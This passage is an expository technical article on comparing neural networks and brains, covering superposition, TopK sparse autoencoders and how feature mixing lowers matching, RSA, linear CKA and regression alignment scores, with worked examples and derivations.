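# Comparing neural networks and brains through sparse autoencoder codes

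## Neurons, features and alignment scores

Representational alignment is the study of how similarly two systems respond to the same inputs. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or one of each. A researcher presents the same stimuli, usually images or sentences, to both systems, records the activity they produce, and computes a single number, called an alignment score, from the two recordings. Neuroscientists use these scores to judge which artificial networks resemble the visual or language areas of the brain. Machine learning researchers use them to test whether networks that started from different random weights learn the same internal representations.

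The recordings list the activity of neurons. In an artificial network, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer, a number that the layer computes for each input. Researchers are often more interested in features, the properties of the input that a system represents, such as the presence of a cat's face or a wheel. A network can spread one feature over many neurons, and a second network can spread the same feature differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, suspected that this difference lowers the similarity score between two systems even when they represent the same features. Before computing the score, they tried replacing the neurons with the code of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network meant to separate the features.

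### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

In the simplest arrangement, each neuron responds to one feature. Some neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many others respond to several unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

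One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if it assigns each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of a neuron of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They credited earlier interpretability papers with the speculation and noted closely related ideas in compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) and in the study of population codes in the brain. Their contribution was to show superposition arising in small networks they had trained.

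In symbols, let $z$ be the list of feature values for one input and $y$ the list of neuron activities. Then

$$y = Az,$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. Superposition means that $A$ has more columns than rows.

Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent three features: a cat's face, a wheel and printed text. Each feature has the value 1 when it is in the image and 0 otherwise. Here are two ways the neurons could represent them.

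| Feature | System 1, neuron 1 | System 1, neuron 2 | System 2, neuron 1 | System 2, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Text | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

In System 1, the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. According to Elhage and colleagues, this is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. System 2 uses one neuron only for the wheel and represents the cat and the text at opposite ends of the other, which they call an antipodal pair. Three of the four neurons are polysemantic. The activity pattern (1, 0) represents a cat in System 1 and a wheel in System 2, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would suggest that the two systems encode different information about cats.

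A later layer can still read the features out of either system. For each feature, it multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the products, and sets negative sums to zero. For a picture of a cat in System 1, the sums are 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so only the cat remains once the negative sums are set to zero. This works in both systems for every image that contains a single feature.

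Errors arise when features occur together. A cat next to some text produces (0, 1) plus (0, −1) in System 2, which is (0, 0), the same as a blank image. In System 1 the same picture produces (0.5, −0.87), from which the readout recovers both features at half strength. These errors matter less when features are rare. If each of the three features appears independently in 5% of images, about 13.5% of images contain exactly one of them and only 0.7% contain two or more. In exchange for confusing a few rare combinations, a system can represent an extra feature.

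A network therefore benefits more from superposition when its features are sparse, meaning that they are zero for most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. A version without the step that sets negative values to zero never stored more features than it had neurons. Larger layers can store more features this way because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

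It is harder to establish how far this picture applies to full-sized networks. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) use identifiability theory, which concerns when a trained model must recover the variables behind its data. They argue that networks trained for classification do recover those variables, up to a linear mixing of the kind that $A$ describes. But nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, and measuring superposition exactly requires one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) therefore uses a toy network with 100 known features and 20 hidden neurons. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", while conceding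 that this is slightly circular. In what follows, a feature is one variable that a system represents and that is zero for most inputs.

How much $A$ differs between networks is also an open question. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence how networks group them. Their toy networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that always occur together at right angles. If grouping were random, comparing networks would immediately reveal the polysemantic neurons, but two networks that learn from the same data might arrive at similar arrangements. The problem for alignment scores would then be smaller than the example suggests.

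### The TopK sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code has more entries, called latents, than the input, but only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each latent represents one feature, so that the code approximates $z$, whereas the neurons give only $Az$.

The version that matters most here is the TopK SAE. Makhzani and Frey proposed the underlying idea in 2013, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, turned it into a recipe for very large SAEs, up to 16 million latents on the activity of GPT-4. The SAE first multiplies the layer's activity $y$ by an encoder matrix and adds an offset, which gives every latent a provisional value. It then keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

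$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

A decoder rebuilds the activity from what is left:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary, one direction per latent, and the rebuilt activity is a sum of at most $k$ of them. Training uses no human labels and adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activity.

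Suppose someone builds an SAE for System 1 with three latents, $k=1$, zero offsets, and the three feature directions as both encoder rows and dictionary. A picture of a wheel gives the activity (−0.5, 0.87). The provisional values are −0.5 for the cat latent, 1 for the wheel and −0.5 for the text. Only the wheel latent is kept, and the decoder returns (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. A second SAE, built the same way for System 2, receives (1, 0) for the same picture and also ends with the wheel latent at 1 and the rest at zero. The codes therefore match even though the neuron activities differ. Both SAEs were given the right dictionary, whereas a real one has to find it from activity alone. With $k=1$, they also cannot record two features at once.

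Earlier SAEs made their codes sparse by adding a penalty to the loss based on the code's total size. That penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, and the experimenter has to tune its strength by trial. With TopK, the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly. The other main choice is the expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the number of neurons, which is 1.5 in the example. If there are too few latents, some features will not be represented. More latents and a larger $k$ both make reconstruction easier, but good reconstruction alone is weak evidence of good features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly if its dictionary densely covered the whole space, but its latents would have no structure.

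Wide SAEs have a practical defect too. A latent that never makes it into the top $k$ contributes nothing to the output, so training has no way to improve it, and it stays dead. Gao and colleagues, who counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens (word fragments) without activation, found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures. They used two. They started the encoder off as the transpose of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss that sets the dead latents to work on whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct. In the form that Longon and colleagues use,

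$$\mathcal L = \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2,\qquad e = y-\hat y,\qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z_{\text{dead}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\hat z_{\text{dead}}$ holds the provisional values of the dead latents and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. With both measures only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

The auxiliary loss is still in use, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, a relative of the SAE. It does not always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, two newer SAE variants still accumulated them when only about 15 latents could be active at once. Most of these fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive by the usual criterion, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution. Dead latents are a problem for alignment scores because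 a column of zeros cannot be correlated with anything. Longon and colleagues delete them before scoring, which removed at most roughly 3% of latents in their image networks.

### The families of alignment score

Every alignment score starts from two tables, one per system, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of that system's neurons. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) puts the number of methods for comparing such tables above 30 and sorts them into two broad groups, those that map one system's neurons onto the other's and those that compare how each system relates the stimuli to one another.

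Matching scores are the strictest mapping scores. They pair each neuron of one system with a neuron of the other, choose the pairing that makes the correlations as high as possible, and average them. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) handles systems of unequal size by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners, as long as every neuron on both sides gets its full share. This constraint avoids a problem with semi-matching, a looser variant that matches each neuron of the first system to its most correlated partner, even one already taken. Under semi-matching, a wide network looks similar to almost everything. The paper gives an example in which two three-neuron networks score 0 against each other while both score a perfect 1 against the same six-neuron network.

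Regression scores are more permissive. They measure how well a weighted sum of all the neurons in a source system predicts each neuron in a target system, usually on stimuli not used for fitting. The result depends on which system is the source.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) belongs to the other group of measures. It computes how similar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, separately for each system, and then correlates the two resulting tables. If both systems respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a cat and a bus, the score is high, whichever neurons produce those responses. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) as a way to compare networks. Linear CKA also compares tables of similarities, using the inner product of responses after subtracting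 each neuron's mean. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less of each table. For each stimulus, it lists the few other stimuli with the closest responses in each system and measures how much the two lists overlap.

These families differ in which changes of basis (ways of re-expressing the same activity in new coordinates) leave the score unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) tabulates this for many measures. The last column below gives three of the scores for the two-neuron example, assuming that the three features vary independently and by the same amount.

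| Family | What it compares | Changes that leave the score alone | System 1 against System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Paired neurons | Reordering the neurons | 0.79 |
| Linear regression (share of variance explained) | Target neurons and weighted sums of source neurons | Any invertible linear change of the source; rotation of the target | 0.89 from 1 to 2; 0.83 from 2 to 1 |
| Linear CKA | Tables of inner products between stimuli | Rotation; uniform scaling | 0.84 |
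| RSA | Tables of similarity between stimuli | Depends on the measure of similarity | Depends on the measure |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Lists of closest stimuli | Rotation and uniform scaling, with cosine similarity | Depends on the stimuli |

Khosla and Williams count RSA among the scores that rotation does not affect, which is correct if RSA measures the similarity of two responses with an inner product or a Euclidean distance. The original version of RSA correlates the two responses across neurons, and Klabunde and colleagues list that version as sensitive to rotation.

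All the numeric scores in the table are below 1, although the two systems hold the same three features. If System 2 were System 1's triangle turned by 45 degrees, regression and linear CKA would both be exactly 1, and only the matching score would drop, to 0.71. But no rotation or other invertible change of two coordinates turns a triangle into an antipodal pair, because the two systems lose different information. All three features together cancel to zero in System 1, while the cat and the text cancel in System 2. Even regression, the most flexible of these scores, is therefore below 1. On images with at most one of the features, the ideal SAE codes are identical, so every score in the table would be 1 if computed on those codes.

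Researchers disagree about how much an alignment score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should ignore every invertible linear change, since the next layer of a network could undo the change without affecting the output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such changes do affect training. They also proved that once a representation has at least as many neurons as there are stimuli, a score that ignores these changes generally cannot distinguish it from any other. They preferred to ignore only rotations and uniform scaling. Khosla and Williams think this still ignores too much, because the responses of individual neurons are preserved above chance between networks, and a score that ignores rotation cannot detect this.

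Networks trained only on a task, such as recognising objects, develop representations that resemble those in the visual areas of primates. Neuroscientists now use alignment scores as the benchmark for these models. They rank the models by score and then ask whether the architecture, the training objective or the training data explains the ranking. No neuron in an artificial network has a known counterpart in a brain recording, so the score has to tolerate some change of coordinates, and researchers usually use regression. The reliability of the ranking therefore depends on the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites neuroscience work in which the choice of measure profoundly altered which models looked most like the brain.

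### Higher scores and more faithful scores

Replacing neurons with SAE latents often raises an alignment score, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is for. A score becomes more faithful when it more closely tracks how many features the two systems share, and raising it does not guarantee this. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) expresses the amount of sharing as an overlap ratio, the number of shared features divided by the geometric mean of the numbers of features in each system. The ratio runs from 0 for systems with no features in common to 1 for systems with identical features. A faithful score ranks pairs of systems by this ratio, so it has to be lower for pairs that overlap less.

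Scores on raw neurons can fail this test badly. In simulations with random mixing matrices, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of systems with identical features against pairs that shared only some. They found that the partly overlapping pair could score higher when the identical pair had squeezed its features into fewer neurons. The scores were too low and, worse, in the wrong order, which adding the same amount to all of them would not have fixed.

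Scores can also be too high. Gröger and colleagues show that linear CKA and similar measures have a positive baseline even for two unrelated representations, and that this baseline grows roughly as the number of neurons divided by the number of stimuli. They also found that comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match inflates scores, which favours deep networks because they offer more pairs to choose from. When they corrected for both effects, much of the reported convergence between large networks disappeared on scores such as CKA, though agreement between nearest neighbours survived. An SAE code is wider than the layer it came from, often several times wider, so the extra width could in principle account for part of any rise in score.

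Even a perfect method should not always return 1 for systems that share all their features. Liu and colleagues argue that if one system keeps two features separable and the other does not, the systems are genuinely misaligned and the score should reflect that. The cat beside the text is an example. A decoder that looks for the sparsest explanation can recover both features from System 1, but System 2 produces the same activity as it does for a blank image. If the stimuli included enough pictures like this, a faithful score for these two systems would have to be lower.

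## How mixing lowers each alignment score

The two-neuron example gave scores below 1 for systems with identical features. To find where the loss comes from in general, write both systems in terms of the features they share. Let $Z$ be a table of feature values with one row for each of $n$ features and one column for each stimulus. The recordings from systems $a$ and $b$ are then

$$Y_a = A_a Z,\qquad Y_b = A_b Z,$$

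where each mixing matrix has one row per neuron and one column per feature. Longon and colleagues start from this model, and so do Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, another version of the paper from which the overlap ratio comes. Both systems have the same $Z$, so any score below 1 has to come from a difference between $A_a$ and $A_b$.

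Both groups also assume that the features are white, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. The mean does not matter, because the scores subtract it. The other two conditions are restrictive, because wheels tend to appear in the same photographs as roads and some features are far more common than others.

In return, the algebra becomes short. The activity of a neuron is a weighted sum of features, and its weights are one row of the mixing matrix. When the features are white, the covariance of two neurons is simply the sum, over features, of the products of their weights. The full table of covariances between the neurons of system $a$ and those of system $b$ is therefore

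$$C = A_a A_b^{\top}.$$

Longon and colleagues write their matrices with features as rows, so in their notation the same product is $A_a^{\top}A_b$. This product and each system's table of covariances, $A_aA_a^{\top}$ and $A_bA_b^{\top}$, determine every score below.

### Matching scores

A matching score uses correlations, so first rescale every neuron to variance 1. Each row of a mixing matrix then has length 1, and $C$ holds correlations. If both systems have $m$ neurons, the one-to-one score is

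$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing the neurons. The feature values have dropped out, and only the mixing matrices remain.

Soft matching replaces the pairing with a table of weights $P$:

$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac{1}{m_a},\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{m_b}.$$

With two neurons on one side and three on the other, the weights must total 1/2 for each of the two and 1/3 for each of the three, so at least one of the three is matched to both neurons on the other side. Khosla and Williams show that when the systems have equal numbers of neurons, the best table is a one-to-one pairing. Semi-matching drops the constraint on the totals for the neurons $j$, so the score becomes $\frac{1}{m_a}\sum_i\max_j C_{ij}$. Longon and colleagues choose the semi-matching partners on one part of the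 stimuli and compute the correlations on another, so that a chance correlation in the first part does not raise the score.

The one-to-one score reaches 1 only if every neuron has a partner that mixes the same features in the same proportions. Longon and colleagues add that the partner may differ by a sign flip, but this does not follow from their definition. They use signed correlations, as Khosla and Williams do, so a neuron's correlation with its sign-flipped copy is −1. For example, if a system has two uncorrelated neurons and one is flipped in the copy, pairing each neuron with its own copy gives correlations of 1 and −1, while the other pairing gives two zeros. The score is 0 either way. A sign flip would leave the score unchanged if it used absolute correlations. The error matters less for the sparse codes that Longon and colleagues compare, because negative latent values are set to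 zero in those codes.

Suppose every neuron of system $a$ responds to a single feature, while a neuron of system $b$ mixes three features equally. The mixed neuron's three weights are each $1/\sqrt3$, so its correlation with any of the three matching neurons is 0.58. With $n$ features in the mix, the correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.32 for ten features. If 300 single-feature neurons are compared with 100 neurons that each add up a different three of those features, soft matching divides the weight of each mixed neuron among its three features, and the population score is also 0.58.

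In the second example, both systems mix features in pairs, but the pairs are shifted. With six features, system $a$ might combine (1,2), (3,4) and (5,6), while system $b$ combines (2,3), (4,5) and (6,1). Each neuron then shares one feature with each of two neurons in the other system. Its correlation with either is $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}=0.5$, and no matching of neurons between the systems gives a higher correlation.

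The drop in matching score in these examples partly reflects lost information, because if features 1 and 2 appear only in a neuron that adds them, no later layer can tell them apart. But the score can also fall when no information is lost. For example, one system might have a neuron for each of two features, while the other has one neuron proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. The second system has as many neurons as features, so it has no superposition, and adding or subtracting its neurons recovers both features exactly. The matching score is still 0.71, so superposition is only one possible reason for a low score.

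### RSA and linear CKA

Scores that compare stimuli with one another are immune to rotation, but not to superposition. Take the responses to two stimuli with feature values $z_s$ and $z_t$. Their inner product is

$$y_s^{\top}y_t = z_s^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_t = z_s^{\top}G\,z_t,\qquad G=A^{\top}A.$$

The Gram matrix $G$ contains the inner product of every pair of feature directions. If all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, $G$ is the identity, and two stimuli are exactly as similar as their features. With more features than neurons, some directions have to overlap, so stimuli with no feature in common can appear alike or opposed. In the cat, wheel and text example, a picture of a cat and a picture of text have a similarity of −0.5 in System 1 and −1 in System 2.

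RSA correlates these similarities across pairs of different stimuli. With white features the similarities average to zero, so their covariance is the average product

$$\mathbb E\big[(z_s^{\top}G_a z_t)(z_t^{\top}G_b z_s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[z_s^{\top}G_aG_b\,z_s\big]=\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b).$$

The first step averages over $z_t$, whose covariance matrix is the identity, and the second does the same for $z_s$. (The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.) Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the result of Liu and colleagues:

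$$\text{RSA}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. Linear CKA converges to the same expression as the number of stimuli grows. The result covers RSA based on inner products, but not the original version of RSA.

The numerator of linear CKA, $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$, equals $\lVert C\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squares of all the entries of $C$. $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)$ is the same sum for system $a$'s own table $A_aA_a^{\top}$. One-to-one matching uses one entry of $C$ for each neuron and keeps its sign, whereas linear CKA squares every entry and adds them all, so neither flipping nor rotating the neurons affects it. For the cat, wheel and text example, the squares in $C$ add up to 4 and the square roots of the two sums in the denominator are 2.12 and 2.24,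 which gives the 0.84 in the earlier table. For the shifted pairs, six of the nine entries of $C$ are 0.5, so the numerator is 1.5. The three neurons within each system are uncorrelated, so the denominator is 3 and the score is 0.5.

### Linear regression

Regression looks for the weights $\hat W$ that best predict the target's neurons from the source's. With many stimuli and white features, the solution and the share of variance it explains are

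$$\hat W = A_bA_a^{\top}(A_aA_a^{\top})^{-1},\qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert A_b-\hat W A_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_b\rVert_F^2}.$$

Geometrically, each target neuron's $n$ feature weights define a point in $n$-dimensional space. Regression can only predict weighted sums of the source's rows, which form a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the source has neurons. It finds the point in that subspace closest to each target neuron, and the matrix $A_b-\hat WA_a$ contains the residuals.

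If the source has at least as many independent neurons as there are features, its neurons span the whole feature space, and $R^2$ is 1 however the target mixes the features. The regression score therefore falls only when the source has too few independent neurons to keep all its features linearly available. This is why the score can depend so much on which system is the source. The 300 single-feature neurons predict the 100 mixed ones perfectly, but in the other direction each sum explains only a third of the variance of each of its features.

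The table collects the three examples.

| Pair of systems | Matching | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$, first to second | Regression $R^2$, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single-feature neurons; their sum and difference | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 single-feature neurons; 100 sums of three features | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of features; shifted pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

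### Random mixing

The mixing matrices in these examples are structured. In the opposite case, every weight in both matrices is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Liu and colleagues work out linear CKA and RSA for this case by averaging the numerator and denominator separately.

Let both systems have $m$ neurons. The table $C$ has $m^2$ entries, and each is a sum of $n$ products of independent weights, so its expected square is $n\sigma^4$. The numerator is therefore $m^2n\sigma^4$ on average. The denominator is the corresponding sum for a system's own table $AA^{\top}$. Its $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal entries behave exactly like the entries of $C$ and contribute $m(m-1)n\sigma^4$. The $m$ diagonal entries are much larger, because each compares a neuron with itself and is a sum of $n$ squares. If the weights are Gaussian, the expected square of a diagonal entry is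 $(n^2+2n)\sigma^4$. Dividing one average by the other gives

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{m^2n}{m(m-1)n+m(n^2+2n)}=\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

Other weight distributions change the constant slightly, but the score is still close to $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two systems that each compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons have an expected linear CKA of about 0.09.

The other scores are also low. The source's rows span a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional feature space, which captures on average a fraction $m/n$ of any target neuron's variance. In the same example $R^2$ is 0.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and actual activity. The correlation between two randomly mixed neurons varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The semi-matching score, which uses the best of 100 candidates, is therefore typically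 about 0.08, and the one-to-one matching score cannot exceed it.

Squeezed systems can score this low even when their features are still recoverable. Results from compressed sensing imply that a suitable method can recover sparse features from a random mixture if there are enough neurons. If at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active at once, the number of neurons needed is some constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. With 1,000 features and 8 active, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 39. The exact constant is unknown, so 39 neurons may be somewhat too few, but the order of magnitude is right. At 39 neurons, the expected CKA is about 0.04.

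The next table applies the two formulas to other levels of sparsity. In every row the two systems have the same 1,000 features.

| Active features $k$ | Neurons at $k\ln(n/k)$ | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ | Neurons at five times that | Linear CKA | Regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 62 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 39 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 193 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 110 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 551 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
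| 64 | 176 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 880 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The sparser the features, the lower the scores at the point where recovery becomes possible. This is because a network can pack very sparse features into very few neurons, and the scores depend on the number of neurons, not on whether the packing is reversible.

Liu and colleagues tested the formulas in simulations. For each of 16,384 stimuli, they drew 1,000 feature values between 0 and 1, kept the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero. They mixed the result with two independent Gaussian matrices and computed RSA, linear CKA and $R^2$, averaging over 200 pairs of matrices for each setting. They varied $k$ from 2 to 64 and the number of neurons from one-fifth to five times $k\ln(n/k)$. All three scores fell steadily as the number of neurons shrank, closely matching the theoretical curves. Although the features were identical throughout, the scores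 were still rising with the number of neurons well inside the range where recovery should be possible.

This agreement confirms the algebra, including the step of dividing one average by another. It also shows that the formulas remain accurate when the features are not perfectly white, since keeping exactly $k$ of them means that keeping one makes the others slightly less likely to be kept. It is not evidence that trained networks mix their features at random, because the simulation draws its matrices from the distribution the theory assumes.

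### Partly shared features and reversed rankings

Real systems will usually have only some features in common. Let system $a$ have $l_a$ features and system $b$ have $l_b$, of which $l_{ab}$ are shared. The mixing matrix of each system then has zeros in the columns of the features it lacks. Liu and colleagues found the combined effect of overlap and compression hard to separate analytically and turned to simulation. For Gaussian mixing, though, the averages from the last section extend to this case. Only shared features contribute to the covariance between a neuron in $a$ and a neuron in $b$, so the expected square of an entry of $C$ is now $l_{ab}\sigma^4$ instead of $n\sigma^4$. The result is

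$$\text{CKA}\approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+l_a+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_b}{m_b+l_b+1}},\qquad u=\frac{l_{ab}}{\sqrt{l_al_b}}.$$

The first factor is the overlap ratio, which a faithful score should track. The other two depend only on how tightly each system compresses its features. If every pair had the same compression, these two factors would be constant and the score would rank the pairs correctly. In the simulations with equal compression, CKA rose steadily with the overlap.

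When compression varies, a pair of systems that shares more features can get a lower alignment score. Liu and colleagues tested pairs in which each system had $l = 1,000$ features, $k$ of them active at once, and the overlap ratio ranged from 0.7 to 1. System $a$ had $3k\ln(l/k)$ neurons, and system $b$ had between $k\ln(l/k)$ and $3k\ln(l/k)$. They repeated the experiment with 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the features active, and at each level they found pairs with partial overlap that outscored a pair with complete overlap.

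At 5% sparsity, system $a$ has 449 neurons. The formula gives an expected CKA of 0.20 when system $a$ is paired with a 150-neuron system that has all the same features, and 0.22 when it is paired with a 449-neuron system that shares only 700 of the 1,000 features.

With 150 neurons, the smaller system is right at the recovery scale, so it may really have lost some features, and its low score may be justified. The reversal is milder with 300 neurons, but it does not vanish. The system that shares every feature then scores 0.27, while a system of 449 neurons that shares 90% of the features scores 0.28.

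This reversal is more serious than the low scores themselves. If every candidate model scored too low by the same proportion, their ranking against the same brain recording would not change. Here, though, a neuroscientist would choose the model that lacks 300 of the features, and might credit its architecture or training data for a result that came from its width. Dividing out the two compression factors would restore the order in the Gaussian model, but doing so requires the number of features in each system, which nobody knows for a real network or a brain.

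The same argument could explain the common finding that larger models have higher alignment scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply compress their features less. The formula is consistent with this, but equally consistent with larger models sharing more features, since either change raises the score.

### Unequal features and related mixing

How far these numbers carry over to real systems depends on the two assumptions behind them, white features and independent mixing.

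The first matters a great deal. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, reached nearly the same formula from a different problem. Electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain area, and they wanted to know how this affects linear CKA. For two populations that are in truth perfectly aligned, they found an expected score of about

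$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_a-1}{m_a}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_b-1}{m_b}\right)}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective dimension of the full population's activity. To compute it, take the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions of the activity and form $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. If $n$ directions have equal variance, $\gamma$ is $n$, and with $m$ neurons on each side the formula becomes $m/(m+n-1)$. This is the random-mixing result again, apart from a small difference that comes from rescaling the neurons to equal variance.

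When a few directions carry most of the variance, $\gamma$ can be far smaller than the number of features. With 100 neurons and an effective dimension of 50, the expected score is 0.67, even if there are 1,000 features. The 0.09 score therefore applies only when all 1,000 features vary independently and equally.

A higher score of this kind is not a more faithful one. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA compares the principal directions of the two systems and weights each pair by the product of their variances. Suppose one feature is present in 10% of images and another in 1%, and each has the value 1 when present and the same strength in both systems. The common feature has about nine times the variance, so it contributes about 80 times as much to the numerator. Two systems could agree on 50 common features, disagree on hundreds of rare ones, and still score close to 1. Correlations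 between features have a similar effect, because they concentrate the variance in fewer directions. When features are correlated, $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a\Sigma G_b\Sigma)$ replaces $\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ in the formula, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features.

Chun and colleagues also propose a correction that does not use sparse codes. In the random-mixing derivation, the score is low because the denominator includes terms that compare each neuron with itself, while the numerator does not. Their estimator leaves those terms out. In a synthetic test with 300 equal dimensions and 200 neurons per population, where the standard formula gives 0.40, the corrected score was close to the true value of 1.

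They then applied it to recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of natural images. They split the electrodes in one visual area of one animal into two groups, which should be perfectly aligned on average. The corrected score stayed near 1 even with few electrodes, while the usual estimators were much too low and varied with the number of electrodes, which shows that this kind of deflation occurs in real neural data.

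In the Gaussian model with partial overlap, leaving out the self-comparisons would make the expected score exactly $u$ and remove the reversed rankings without extracting any features. This weakens the case for sparse codes in the same setting that Liu and colleagues use to show the problem. But the correction treats each system's neurons as random draws from a large population, and it can fail when they are not. In the shifted-pairs example, the neurons within each system are uncorrelated, so leaving out the self-comparisons makes the denominator zero and the corrected score undefined.

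The assumption of independent mixing is harder to check, and it is one of two assumptions that Liu and colleagues say their analysis depends on. If the two systems mix features in related ways, for which there is some evidence from single neurons, the scores would be higher than the random formula predicts.

Older results on linear CKA show that the complete random model cannot describe every network. With Gaussian mixing and white features, any two equally wide systems in superposition have an expected CKA below one half, because $m$ is smaller than $n$. A score of 0.9 would require about nine neurons per feature. Yet Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image classifiers that started from different random weights approached 1 as the layers became wider. In those networks, either there were fewer features than neurons, or a few directions dominated the variance, or the arrangements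 were related. The last layer before the output supports the second explanation, since the two networks shared only about 10 dimensions there, which is also the number of classes in the data.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether the scores order comparisons correctly. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in a second network of the same design. The corresponding layer had the highest linear CKA 99.3% of the time and the highest linear regression score 45.4% of the time. CKA can evidently order some comparisons well despite any superposition there may have been. But a network's layers differ in many ways besides the number of features they share, so this result does not rule out the reversals described above.

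### What the scores measure instead

Liu and colleagues think RSA, CKA and regression scores reflect both which features a system has and how it arranges them over its neurons. They do not conclude that the scores are badly constructed, only that they are the wrong quantity for a researcher who wants to know just which features a system has.

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove that linear CKA equals the normalised average agreement between linear readouts from two systems. The average is over uncorrelated random targets, each of which assigns every stimulus a number that a later stage of processing might need to compute. For each target, each system's readout is the one that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights. Under this penalty, each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance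 with the target.

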